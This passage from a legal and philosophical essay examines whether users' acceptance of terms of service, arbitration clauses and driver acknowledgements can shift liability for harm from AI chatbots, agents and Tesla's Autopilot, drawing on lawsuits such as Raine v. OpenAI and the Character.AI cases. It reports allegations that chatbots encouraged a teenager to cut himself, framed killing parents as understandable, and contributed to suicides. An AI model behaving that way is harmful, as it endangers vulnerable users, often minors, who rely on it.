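# Public consent and liability for harm caused by autonomous AI

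## What agreement can shift, and what makes it count

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. When an artificial intelligence system injures someone, the company that built it may have to pay, which gives the company a reason to take care. Companies facing such claims often argue that someone else should bear the loss because of an agreement, such as terms of service that a user accepted, a driver's acknowledgement, a city's permit, a ballot measure, or a statute. Whether they are right depends on who agreed, to what, and in exchange for what.

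Liability differs from both blame and causing the harm. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, use an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship. A court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. The captain caused the wreck and deserves the blame, but the employer is liable for the losses. An AI case has more parties. The developer builds the system, a second business may deploy it, and a user uses it. A bystander is someone the system harms who neither used it nor agreed to anything about it.

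### A death and a set of terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing reported by Asianet Newsable, the company said that he had risk factors years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

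The filing also relied on the terms of use, through which OpenAI tries to shift the duty to take care, the cost of harm and the blame to users. The terms make precaution the user's job by forbidding the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and telling users not to rely on its output as their only source of facts. They also bar tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional takes part. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, read the aim as being to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. To shift the cost, the terms say that use is "at your sole risk" and limit what OpenAI owes. According to Futurism, the filing blamed the harm on Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told PC Gamer and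 other outlets that the response was "disturbing", and objected in particular to the claim that the teenager had broken the terms.

Fourth, an agreement can change the forum, meaning the court or private arbitrator that decides the dispute. The Raines sued in a public court, but many contracts would have sent them elsewhere. In *Consent and Dispute Resolution Clauses*, the legal scholar Nancy Kim notes that clauses that set the forum appear in the boilerplate of everything from negotiated paper agreements to website terms.

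### Where the cost falls without an agreement

To win a negligence claim, an injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, breached it, and so caused the harm. Plaintiffs have relied heavily on this theory against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October 2026 accusing the company of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reviewed thirteen new complaints that month, eight from state attorneys general.

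Duty is often the first issue in dispute. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. This argument concerns what the law requires of OpenAI, and its merits would be the same if nobody had accepted any terms.

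Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. A manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or a missing warning can be enough, in some cases without proof that anyone was careless. Defendants in software cases often dispute that software is a product. If both kinds of claim fail, or a rule shields the developer from them, the injured person bears the loss unless a fund or an insurer covers it.

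Lawyers have several tools for changing this starting point.

| Tool | What it does | What it moves | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Gives up a claim for compensation | Cost | The person who would claim |
| Cap or other exculpatory clause | Limits or excludes what one side must pay | Cost | The other party to the contract |
| Arbitration clause | Sends the dispute to a private arbitrator | Forum | Both parties to the contract |
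| Indemnity | Commits one party to cover what another has to pay | Cost, between those two | The party making the promise |
| Assumption of risk | Defends a claim on the ground that the injured person knew the danger and accepted it | Care and cost | The injured person, in words or by conduct |
| Liability shield | Bars or limits suits against a class of defendants | Cost | A legislature or the voters |

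The last column matters most for bystanders. A liability shield can extinguish a bystander's claim even though the bystander agreed to nothing, whereas an indemnity preserves the claim and changes only who ends up paying it.

### Permission and release

A patient who agrees to an operation lets the surgeon do something that would otherwise be an assault, but does not thereby give up the right to compensation if the surgeon operates carelessly. Agreeing that an activity may go ahead is permission. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives the usual philosophical account, that competent adults can, by consenting, permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Giving up the right to compensation is a release, which takes a further agreement.

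People can usually withdraw permission, as when a passenger gets out of the car or a city revokes a permit. A contract, however, is meant to hold people to their word after they have changed their minds, as *Consent and Contracts* (Kim 2019) explains. A release therefore matters only after an injury, when the person who signed it would most want to withdraw it.

Permission and release from liability can exist separately. Most permission leaves liability unchanged, so the person who receives it must still pay for any damage they cause. And someone who settles a lawsuit after a crash has released a claim without ever having permitted the crash. Assumption of risk blurs this distinction. A boxer who steps into the ring accepts being punched, so permission for an activity does cover some of the harm that is part of doing it properly. It does not obviously cover harm that comes from doing it badly.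 This boundary is hard to find for an autonomous system because nobody can list in advance which of its errors belong to normal operation.

### When one person's agreement is valid

Accounts of valid consent overlap considerably. In *Relative Consent and Contract Law*, Kim (2017) divides contractual consent into an intentional act, voluntariness and knowledge, and argues that its weight depends on the relationship between the parties, how blameworthy each of them is, and the effects on third parties. In medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes valid consent as sufficiently capacitated, informed and voluntary. An agreement that shifts liability needs all of this. Because it covers future events and can affect other people, it also needs a defined scope and the authority to bind whoever is harmed.

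Information here means the facts that bear on the risk, such as how often a system fails and how badly. Understanding means that the person has taken them in. In *What Does it Mean to Consent?* (2019), the opening chapter of *Consentability*, Kim regards knowledge as perhaps the hardest condition to assess, because cognitive biases distort people's decisions, especially when time passes between the agreement and the act. A user may click "agree" in January and encounter the error in June. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* instead treats the understanding that consent requires as minimal. That seems right for many permissions, but it is harder to accept for a release, where a person gives up a possible payment whose value depends on the probability of harm. Someone who has no idea of that probability cannot tell whether the exchange is fair.

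Better disclosure does not help a person who has no real alternative. In *Contract Consentability*, a response to Kim's book, Zacks (2020) describes a buyer with poor credit who needs a car and can find only one lender, at an interest rate above twenty percent. Writing the contract in plain English would not change the buyer's need for the car. For an AI product, a real alternative might be a competing product without the clause, or the same product at a higher price with the right to sue intact.

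Valid agreement requires capacity, the ability to decide for oneself, which the law generally considers children to lack in matters of contract. In its filing in the Raine case, OpenAI argued that the boy had broken its terms by using ChatGPT while underage, and it also relied on the liability clause in the same terms. American law generally lets a minor cancel a contract, so the argument that he was underage weakens the company's reliance on the clause.

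AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, cause the most trouble over the scope of consent. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, imagine a travel assistant that picks a hotel in a high-risk neighbourhood, for reasons that even its developers may not fully understand, and doubt that the user has consented to the choice. In a second paper, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), they point out that an agent may act differently for two people who make the same request. People can consent to a range of outcomes without knowing which will happen, as investors do, but somebody has usually described the range to the investors.

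The simplest condition to state is that whoever agrees must have the authority to give up the claims in question. A user can give up their own claims, but no setting in a gunman's ChatGPT account could give up the claims of the people he shot. Whether a majority of voters can give up a minority's claims is a separate and harder question.

How strictly these conditions should apply depends on what the person stands to lose. In Kim's hierarchy of interests, as Zacks presents it, money and property rank near the bottom and physical injury ranks higher, and graver threats require more robust consent. Zacks observes that clicking "I agree" is weak evidence of consent at any level, since no one reads the text beside it. Yet the same click may purport to release claims over both a lost file and a death. For the gravest threats, Kim (2019) asks in *A Consentability Framework* whether the state should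 let a person consent to the activity at all.

### The responsibility gap

Some developers may hope to do without anyone's agreement because they think nobody is responsible for what an autonomous system does. Andreas Matthias made the philosophical case for that claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

In this argument, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Whoever switches it on accepts responsibility for that behaviour, and the maker remains responsible for any departure from the specification. For example, a householder is responsible if a candle used normally burns the house down, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning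 after it is sold. The maker did not write the rules it now follows and cannot work them out from the numbers inside a neural network, and the operator has no manual that predicts them. Mistakes are even part of the design, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to gallop to save its battery and then runs into a small child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents controlled that behaviour, so blaming either would be unjust. Society can stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

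The argument's weak point is its choice of which decision to look at. Nobody chose the collision, but a company chose to sell a robot that could gallop in homes with toddlers, and decided how much to test it first. Rubel and colleagues press this reply, and Matthias partly concedes it in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling a learning elevator if the manual did not properly advertise its dangers. The footnote treats this as a separate issue, but for liability it is nearly the whole issue, because a developer that cannot predict what its system will do usually knows this when it launches the system.

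Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, and the argument is weaker when the two differ. Hart's shipowner, for example, paid even though he had not steered the ship. Matthias argues that statistics don't settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators perform well doesn't guarantee that the next one will. That may be true of blame, but a known error rate is very useful for deciding who should pay, because a company can insure against the errors and include the cost in its price.

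### Agency laundering and liability laundering

Rubel and colleagues go further and argue that talk of a responsibility gap can be a way of dodging responsibility. They call this wrong agency laundering and draw its definition from an example. A university department chair wants to abolish a subfield and has the authority to do so, but would rather avoid its members' anger. The chair appoints a committee of people already known to favour abolition, then answers complaints by saying that the committee decided.

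An agent launders its agency, on their definition, when five things hold:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The agent ensures that another person, process or entity plays a causal part in it.
3. The agent credits that process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far the agent itself caused the result.
5. As a consequence, the agent fails to account properly for what happened.

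The fifth condition separates the sham from honest delegation. In a variant called "Democratic Chair", the chair also wants the subfield gone and foresees the vote, but sets up the committee out of a commitment to shared government. That chair owes colleagues only an account of the delegation.

Liability laundering replaces the committee with a consent procedure. It uses a show of consent to make a shift of liability look justified when those who bear the risk did not validly agree to it. The developer designs the procedure or campaigns for it, calls it voluntary or democratic, and then presents the resulting loss as something people chose. As with the committee, a procedure is not a sham just because the developer foresaw a favourable answer or profits from it. Rubel and colleagues also hold that someone can launder agency while otherwise doing nothing wrong, as the chair might if the subfield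 deserved to go. Likewise, a shift of liability could be good policy even if the consent offered in its defence is false.

### Why it might be right to shift the cost

There are good reasons for wanting developers to pay less, starting with the user's control. The user decides whether to ask a chatbot about a tax return or a chest pain, and whether to check the answer. Matthias's candle rests on the same intuition. If developers pay regardless of how carefully users act, careful users subsidise careless ones, and the person best placed to prevent an accident has less reason to do so.

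Lawsuits can also keep useful products away from people. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers highly improbable. A false alarm is frightening and expensive, and a developer that had to pay for each one might withdraw the system, leaving patients with no diagnosis. Zacks makes a similar point about the car loans. Half of the borrowers in the example default, but the other half end up owning a car, and a ban would take that chance from all of them.

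The third consideration is price. Suppose a million people each use a system once a year, and one use in 100,000 causes an injury with damages of $2 million. The ten injuries cost $20 million, or $20 per user. Under full liability, every user pays that $20 as part of the price. Under a release, the price can fall by $20, and users can insure themselves or take the risk. Some evidence from lending supports the idea that customers pay for this kind of protection. Studies that Zacks cites suggest that interest rates rise for all borrowers where lenders face slower foreclosures. Societies also spread losses more widely, and Matthias mentions taxes and insurance as the ordinary means when an accident is no one's fault.

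These reasons support narrower shifts in liability than developers sometimes seek. Users' control over an agent justifies making them pay for harm they could have prevented, but this justification weakens as agents act with less supervision. A cap, compulsory insurance or a public fund can address the fear of ruinous bills without leaving an injured person with nothing. Pricing works best when the party that carries the risk can estimate it, and the developer usually has the failure data. None of these reasons applies to bystanders, who got no discount and had no control.

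Defenders of a shift in liability sometimes argue that sensible people would have agreed to it if asked. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this reasoning for an unconscious accident victim who needs treatment, because that person would have consented if able. But an appeal to what fully rational people would accept is an argument that an arrangement is good, whether or not anyone consents to it. A legislature could limit developers' liability because it found such an argument convincing, but it could not then claim that the people left with the losses had agreed to bear them.

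## Terms of service for chatbots and AI agents

Chatbot users at least do something that the company treats as agreement, even if they only press a button. That act is stronger evidence of consent than a guess about what sensible people would accept. Its legal effect depends on whether it formed a contract and whether the law allows that contract to exclude the claim in dispute.

### Caps, warranties and forums

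OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is" under its *Terms of Use* (2026), with no promise that the service is accurate or fit for any purpose. It excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses and caps its liability for other losses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover its chatbot Claude, disclaim liability for all damages, including direct ones, and also set a cap. Google's terms for Gemini combine "as is" supply with a cap too, according to Loyal Agents (2026), a comparison of the consumer terms for four chatbots. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions, adds a release of "any and all losses" from use of the service and a one-year deadline for claims, according to an automated review by Terms.Law (2026).

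| Company | Most it will pay | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in San Francisco |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Courts in Santa Clara County, California |
| Character.AI | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days |

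The wording of a liability cap can matter as much as the amount. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence and strict liability claims. OpenAI's applies to "aggregate liability under these Terms", so an injured user could argue that a negligence claim arises under the general law and falls outside the cap. Both companies limit their liability only as far as the law permits, so a user cannot tell from the terms whether a court would enforce the cap. Someone who reads "$100" may give up without asking a lawyer, even where a court would not have enforced that limit.

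Arbitration has some advantages for a user with a small complaint. OpenAI holds hearings by videoconference where possible and promises not to seek its legal fees unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. Arbitration is worse for a user with a serious injury, who loses the right to a jury trial and to join a class action. Under Character.AI's terms, the proceedings are also confidential.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

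An agent that books travel or edits files can cause a loss without the user relying on a wrong answer. OpenAI began rolling out Dots, its system of autonomous agents, in October 2026. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access and authority to give the agents and are "responsible for actions they take". Users must also provide oversight suited to the task, monitor their accounts, and promptly raise any mistaken payment with their bank.

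Anthropic likewise makes the user responsible for all "Actions", which include manipulating software, while warning that these may not "operate as you intended". It also requires individual users to indemnify it, whereas OpenAI's consumer terms require this only of businesses and organisations. If Claude deleted another firm's files while tidying a shared drive, the firm could still sue Anthropic because it never agreed to the terms. Anthropic could then ask the user to cover the damages and legal fees, even if the user had not been careless.

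Companies that sell coding tools do much the same. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Replit. Two researchers coded the clauses separately, then discussed the ambiguous ones. They found that the providers consistently left users responsible for whether the code was correct and lawful, often while granting them ownership of it. The providers differed on who pays when a third party sues. Replit and Cursor require users to indemnify them, whereas OpenAI protects its business customers against some copyright claims, provided the customers did not turn off or ignore its safety features.

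Treude objects that the contracts treat handing a task to an agent as simply using a tool. That fits a programmer who reads each suggestion before accepting it, but it fits poorly when an agent changes forty files overnight, because the oversight the contract requires would take up most of the time the agent saves. There is a reasonable case for making users pay when they hand over a credit card with no spending limit, since they chose to give access and could have restricted it. That argument doesn't cover losses caused by a defect in the model, but the contracts don't distinguish between the two.

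Under ordinary agency law, people who appoint a human agent are responsible for what the agent does within the authority they gave, but the agent owes them loyalty and care and must compensate them for a breach. Loyal Agents found that none of the four consumer products it reviewed came with any such duty, so users take on responsibility for an agent's actions without these protections.

### Whether a contract exists

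American courts decide whether an online contract exists under state contract law, and they look for notice and assent. The design of the page usually settles both. Class Action's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article on a law firm's blog, sorts the designs by how much they ask of the user:

- Browsewrap treats merely visiting a website as acceptance.
- Sign-in wrap displays a notice and a link beside a button that the user presses for some other purpose, such as joining.
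- Clickwrap requires a separate act of agreement, for example ticking a box.
- Scrollwrap makes the user scroll through the whole text first.

Courts enforce the designs lower on this list more readily, but each one adds an obstacle between a customer and the product, so companies tend to prefer designs that are harder to enforce.

*Specht v. Netscape* (2002) set the pattern for deciding whether users have agreed to online terms. People downloaded free software by pressing a button, but had to scroll down the page to see the only reference to the licence terms. The federal appeals court in New York held that a reasonably prudent user would not have known of the terms, so pressing "Download" was not agreement to arbitrate. The same court reached the opposite result in *Meyer v. Uber* (2017) because Uber's registration screen was uncluttered, the notice was directly below the button, and the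 link was blue and underlined. It held that a reasonable smartphone user would have understood that registering meant accepting the terms, even without opening them.

The federal appeals court for the western states has since been stricter. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), it required reasonably conspicuous notice and an act, such as a click, that unambiguously shows assent. The websites in the case, which offered rewards such as gift cards, met neither requirement. Their notice was in tiny grey type, with underlined links in the same colour as the surrounding text, and they did not tell visitors that pressing "continue" would count as agreeing. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a divided court refused to enforce a fitness company's arbitration clause because of similar details. For example, the company told customers on one screen that they agreed to the terms by "signing up", but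 the button on that screen read "Continue".

ChatGPT's homepage displays a notice below the message box: "By messaging ChatGPT, an AI chatbot, you agree to our Terms". In May 2026, a user filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of letting outside companies collect what people typed. If the terms bind users, each of them must bring that complaint alone. Class Action questions whether the notice is good enough, because a person can send a question without looking at the notice.

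The doubt is reasonable, though OpenAI has a better case than the companies in *Berman* and *Chabolla* on one point, because its notice names the act that the user performs. Its page is also sparse, like Uber's. However, the court in *Berman* warned that underlining alone often fails to show that words are a link, and OpenAI marks the word "Terms" by underlining it. California judges also consider what kind of transaction the person expected. Someone opening a paid account expects a continuing relationship with rules. A visitor who types one question without an account is acting much like someone using a search engine, and a court could easily hold that no contract was formed.

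### How many people read the terms

A user can have notice of terms without knowing anything in them. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and counted how many opened the licence agreement. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand did, and most of those stayed too briefly to read more than a small part.

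The study tested a serious defence of unread contracts, which is that sellers have a reason to keep their terms decent for everyone if even a minority of buyers read them and shop elsewhere when they are bad. One or two readers per thousand buyers are probably too few to have that effect. Reviewers and journalists might have it instead, but only if they change what people buy.

In an experiment for *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Given a quick way to join, 74 percent skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service would have taken at least 15 minutes to read at an average speed, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. Ninety-three percent accepted the terms, which required them to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98 percent missed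 the clauses planted to catch them. Students joining a social network are not obviously more careless than people opening a chatbot, though they may be more careless than adults buying insurance.

Courts enforce contracts that people haven't read, and with decent reason, since otherwise anyone could escape a bargain by not reading it. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed a middle position in 1960. He argued that people who sign a standard form agree specifically to the few terms they discussed and give blanket assent to the rest, so long as those are not unreasonable or indecent. On this view, a click is fairly good evidence that someone agreed to a monthly price or a ban on spam, but poor evidence that they decided to accept $100 for a lasting injury, because almost nobody who clicks knows they are making that decision.

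### What a valid contract may exclude

Even a carefully read contract cannot exclude everything. The leading American case began when Hugo Tunkl entered a hospital run by the University of California, which made him sign a release of claims for its employees' negligence as a condition of admission. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) the California Supreme Court refused to enforce it. The court listed the features of a transaction that make a release void as contrary to the public interest, and held that a transaction need not have all of them:

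1. The business is of a kind suitable for public regulation.
2. It provides a service of great importance to the public, often a practical necessity.
3. It offers the service to anyone who qualifies.
4. It has much greater bargaining power than its customers.
5. It uses a standard contract and does not let customers pay more for protection against negligence.
6. The customer's person or property comes under its control.

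Chatbots clearly meet the court's factors on open access, bargaining power and the standard contract. A subscription raises the liability cap by no more than the fees paid, and Loyal Agents found that paid consumer tiers left the allocation of risk materially unchanged, so a customer cannot buy the protection that the court had in mind. The companies' best argument is that their services are not necessities. California courts have often upheld releases for gyms and other recreation because people can do without them, and a developer would put a companion chatbot in the same class. That argument would be harder to make for a system that people consult about illness. The control factor applies more strongly to agents than to chatbots, since an agent holds the user's passwords and can spend the user's money.

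A release that is valid under *Tunkl* still does not excuse gross negligence. The California Supreme Court held this in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), where a mother had signed a release so that her disabled daughter could attend a city summer camp, and the girl drowned there. The court defined gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Evidence of what a company knew before launch therefore affects whether its contract is valid, as well as the size of the award.

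Judges can also strike out a term as unconscionable. In California this requires some unfairness in how the parties made the contract and some in its content, and more of one can make up for less of the other. A take-it-or-leave-it form meets the first requirement. If a user challenges its arbitration clause, OpenAI can point to the 30-day opt-out, but users cannot opt out of the cap on liability.

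The liability cap may have the least effect on product liability claims. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, stated in 1998 that sellers of new products cannot use disclaimers to bar or reduce claims for physical injury. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, a user with such a claim may not have to challenge the contract. Some legislatures have also voided clauses that excuse a party from liability.

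A liability cap can leave a user with almost all of a loss. Suppose a user with a free account proves injuries of $2 million. Under a $100 cap, the user would bear $1,999,900 of that. A subscriber with the same injuries who had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year would get $240, or 0.012 percent of the loss. A lawyer working for a third of the award would earn $33 on the free user's claim, so no lawyer would take it. If ten free users had such injuries, the cap would reduce the company's liability from $20 million to $1,000.

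Anthropic states in its terms that it would not offer the service without these limits on its liability, and a free service is a real benefit to the people who use it. But the cap benefits each user only slightly, while ten people bear the loss. Whether users would rather pay for cover is unknown, since the companies do not offer that choice.

### The Character.AI suits

The families of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl sued Character.AI in December 2024. They alleged, among other things, that its chatbots had encouraged the boy to cut himself and had described killing his parents as an understandable response to limits on his screen time. In March 2025 the company asked a federal court in Texas to hold the children to its terms of service and send the case to arbitration.

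When the boy opened his account in July 2023, he had to tick a box beside a link to the terms, a design called clickwrap. By August 2024, when the girl joined, the company had switched to sign-in wrap, which places a notice next to a "Join" or "Continue" button. Character.AI argued that courts routinely enforce both. In its motion, it did not mention *Chabolla*, decided less than two weeks earlier, though that ruling did not bind a Texas court. The company also treated an 11-year-old's agreement as binding, though its published terms as of August 2025 told children that age not to sign up.

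The families claimed the right of minors to cancel a contract. Character.AI mainly responded that an arbitrator, not a judge, should decide that claim. Its terms send every question about whether the agreement is enforceable to the arbitrator, and courts uphold such a clause unless someone challenges it specifically. The company also argued that a minor's contract is valid until the minor cancels it, so being a minor is a defence to the contract and does not prevent one from forming. Two federal appeals courts have accepted this reasoning. Under it, a child who argues that children cannot be held to such contracts must make that argument to the arbitrator the contract appoints.

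Character.AI's fallback argument was that minors cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. Someone had used the girl's account after the families sued, and the complaint stated that the boy would return to the chatbots at the first chance. The rule works poorly here because the company cited the boy's longing for the product as evidence that he accepted its terms, when his parents had described that longing as part of the injury. The rule makes more sense for a teenager who wants a refund on a car but intends to keep driving it.

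The boy's mother, known in court papers as A.F., told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration under a contract that capped its liability at $100 (*Testimony of A.F.*, 2025). She said the company had warned that they would otherwise spend years in appeals. The warning had a legal basis, because a company that loses a motion to compel arbitration can appeal immediately, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that the case must pause during the appeal. According to A.F., Character.AI then refused to take part in the arbitration that the family filed to void the contract, but required her son to give evidence while he was in residential treatment at a mental health institution.

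The motion concerned only the forum. The $100 cap would have mattered later, in front of the arbitrator. Together, the two clauses mean that an arbitrator would decide whether the cap is lawful, out of view of the public and the appeals courts.

Megan Garcia also sued Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Hers was the first wrongful death suit against a chatbot company. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. According to Terms.Law, Garcia, the company, its founders and Google reported a settlement in January 2026, along with settlements of four related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms are secret and the defendants admitted nothing. Character.AI had already announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18. Because these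 cases settled, they will not produce an appeals court ruling on whether a $100 liability cap can apply to an injured child.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused its product by breaching the terms of use. Misuse is a defence in product liability whether or not there was a valid contract. The argument therefore avoids part of the difficulty that Adam was 16 and may not have been bound by a contract.

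The misuse defence is limited because manufacturers generally have to guard against misuse that they can foresee. A chair maker, for example, should expect people to misuse a chair by standing on it to change a light bulb, and should build it accordingly. OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm is evidence that the company foresaw such conversations. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act. OpenAI's denial that ChatGPT caused Adam's death is probably a stronger defence. A jury might also reduce an award because of a user's own conduct, as California law allows in product cases.

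The parents argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out. In October 2025 they amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards around suicide. If they prove that, the liability clause should fail even on a generous reading, because a contract that cannot excuse gross negligence cannot excuse intentional harm either.

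Their case is now one of many. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of suits against OpenAI so that one court could handle the issues they share. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 suits, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 by 1 December. Press reports on the coordinated cases mention neither a trial date for *Raine* nor a ruling on the terms of use.

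Most of the users in the early suits were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces a motion describing eight of the suits. Only two involve minors, and five concern the deaths of users aged 16 to 48. An adult cannot cancel a contract on grounds of age, so in most of these suits, whether the liability cap is enforceable will depend on the rules about public interest, gross negligence and product liability.

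### Relatives, bystanders and states

When a user dies, the law usually recognises two claims. The estate stands in the user's place, so it can pursue whatever the user could have claimed, and the terms apply to it as they would have applied to the user. Close relatives can also sue for wrongful death to recover for their own loss of support and companionship. The Raines are suing in both capacities.

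Whether a user's contract limits the relatives' own wrongful death claim depends on the state. California courts generally treat the claim as separate and belonging to the family, and outside medical malpractice they have usually declined to send relatives to arbitration under an agreement the relatives never made. The Texas Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that a dead worker's family had to arbitrate under his agreement because their claim derived from his.

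A full release is harder for relatives to escape, even in California. After a 19-year-old drowned in a scuba class, an appeals court held in *Madison v. Superior Court* (1988) that the release he had signed defeated his family's suit. The court reasoned that the family had not given up their own rights, but he had accepted the risk, so the defendants had breached no duty to him. OpenAI could try the same argument with its clause on use at the user's "sole risk", but relatives could object that California requires a release of negligence to be clear and explicit, and the clause does not mention negligence. A cap helps a company less against relatives, because it limits the payment without removing the duty.

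The legal position is simpler when the person harmed is a bystander. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged role in the case of a man who killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Any terms the son accepted could at most limit claims that came through him, and a claim for his mother's death does not come through him.

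Governments are not parties to these contracts either. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix note that the complaints share long identical passages and repeat many of the accusations that states had recently settled with Meta. The US Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that an employee's arbitration agreement did not stop a federal agency from suing the employer in court, because the agency had never signed it. The same reasoning should apply to a state that sues to enforce its own laws. A state can obtain penalties and changes to a product without having to overcome the terms that users accepted, though penalties paid to a state do not by themselves compensate the people who were hurt.

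## Tesla drivers' acceptance of responsibility and the Benavides verdict

Tesla asks its drivers to accept that they remain responsible for driving while its software steers. After a crash, the company cites that acceptance as a reason the driver should bear the blame and the cost. Chatbot companies, by contrast, mostly use their terms to limit what they will pay.

### What the driver accepts

The version of Autopilot sold in 2019 combined cruise control that keeps a distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, in which the car can steer and control its speed but a person must watch the road throughout. To use Autosteer for the first time, the owner has to park, turn it on at the touchscreen and "acknowledge and accept its limitations", according to a court filing by Tesla (2025). The owner accepts that Autosteer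 is only for drivers who will keep their hands on the wheel, pay close attention and take over when necessary. A reminder appears at every later use. Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also works on city streets but still leaves the driver responsible for watching the road.

As Tesla described it, the driver's acceptance of responsibility is a promise to be careful, not a release or an indemnity. The driver gets little in return. Tesla asks for it after the purchase, and an owner who refuses loses the use of a feature in a car they already have.

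The promise still helps Tesla in court because it is evidence that the driver knew the rules and broke them. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes blaming the driver as Tesla's strategy in these cases. That strategy worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

### The crash at Key Largo

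George McGee bought a Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo, Florida. On the night of 25 April, he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. Autopilot's cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo as they stood beside it. Benavides, a 22-year-old student, died, and Angulo, her boyfriend, was severely injured.

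Most of these facts were undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn McGee about them or brake. Tesla said the detection came from background software that collected data for future features and had no control over the car.

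McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he had known Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, and that spotting stop signs was his job. But he had also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle. "I trusted the technology too much," he said at the trial, according to *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (Condon, 2025). These statements are consistent because McGee knew he was supposed to be driving but overestimated how well the car could compensate for his inattention. A promise to pay attention does nothing to correct that mistake.

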